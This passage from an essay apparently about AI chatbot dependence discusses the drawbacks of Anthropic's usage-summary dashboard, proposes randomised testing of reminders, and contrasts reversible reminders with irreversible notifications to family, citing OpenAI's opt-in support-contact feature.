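The dashboard also has drawbacks. Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026) compares it to a screen-time tracker that uses more intimate data. It works only if Claude's memory feature is on. Anthropic offers no separate switch to turn the summary off, although Claude creates it only when the user opens the page. People who have lost control of their AI use may never open the page, or may dismiss every reminder.

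Even an inexpensive measure can be useless, so companies should test it. They could randomly assign some users to receive reminders and, a few months later, ask consenting users in both groups about loneliness, time with friends and attempts to cut down. Measuring only minutes of use would not be enough, because someone who leaves a chatbot ten minutes earlier may spend that time scrolling through videos.

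The company could switch off the reminders the next day if they annoyed people or did no good, but it could not take back a message telling a user's mother that her son was dependent on a chatbot. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a feature that lets adults choose in advance whom ChatGPT should notify if they may need support, so the son could at least decide whether his mother is the right person to tell.
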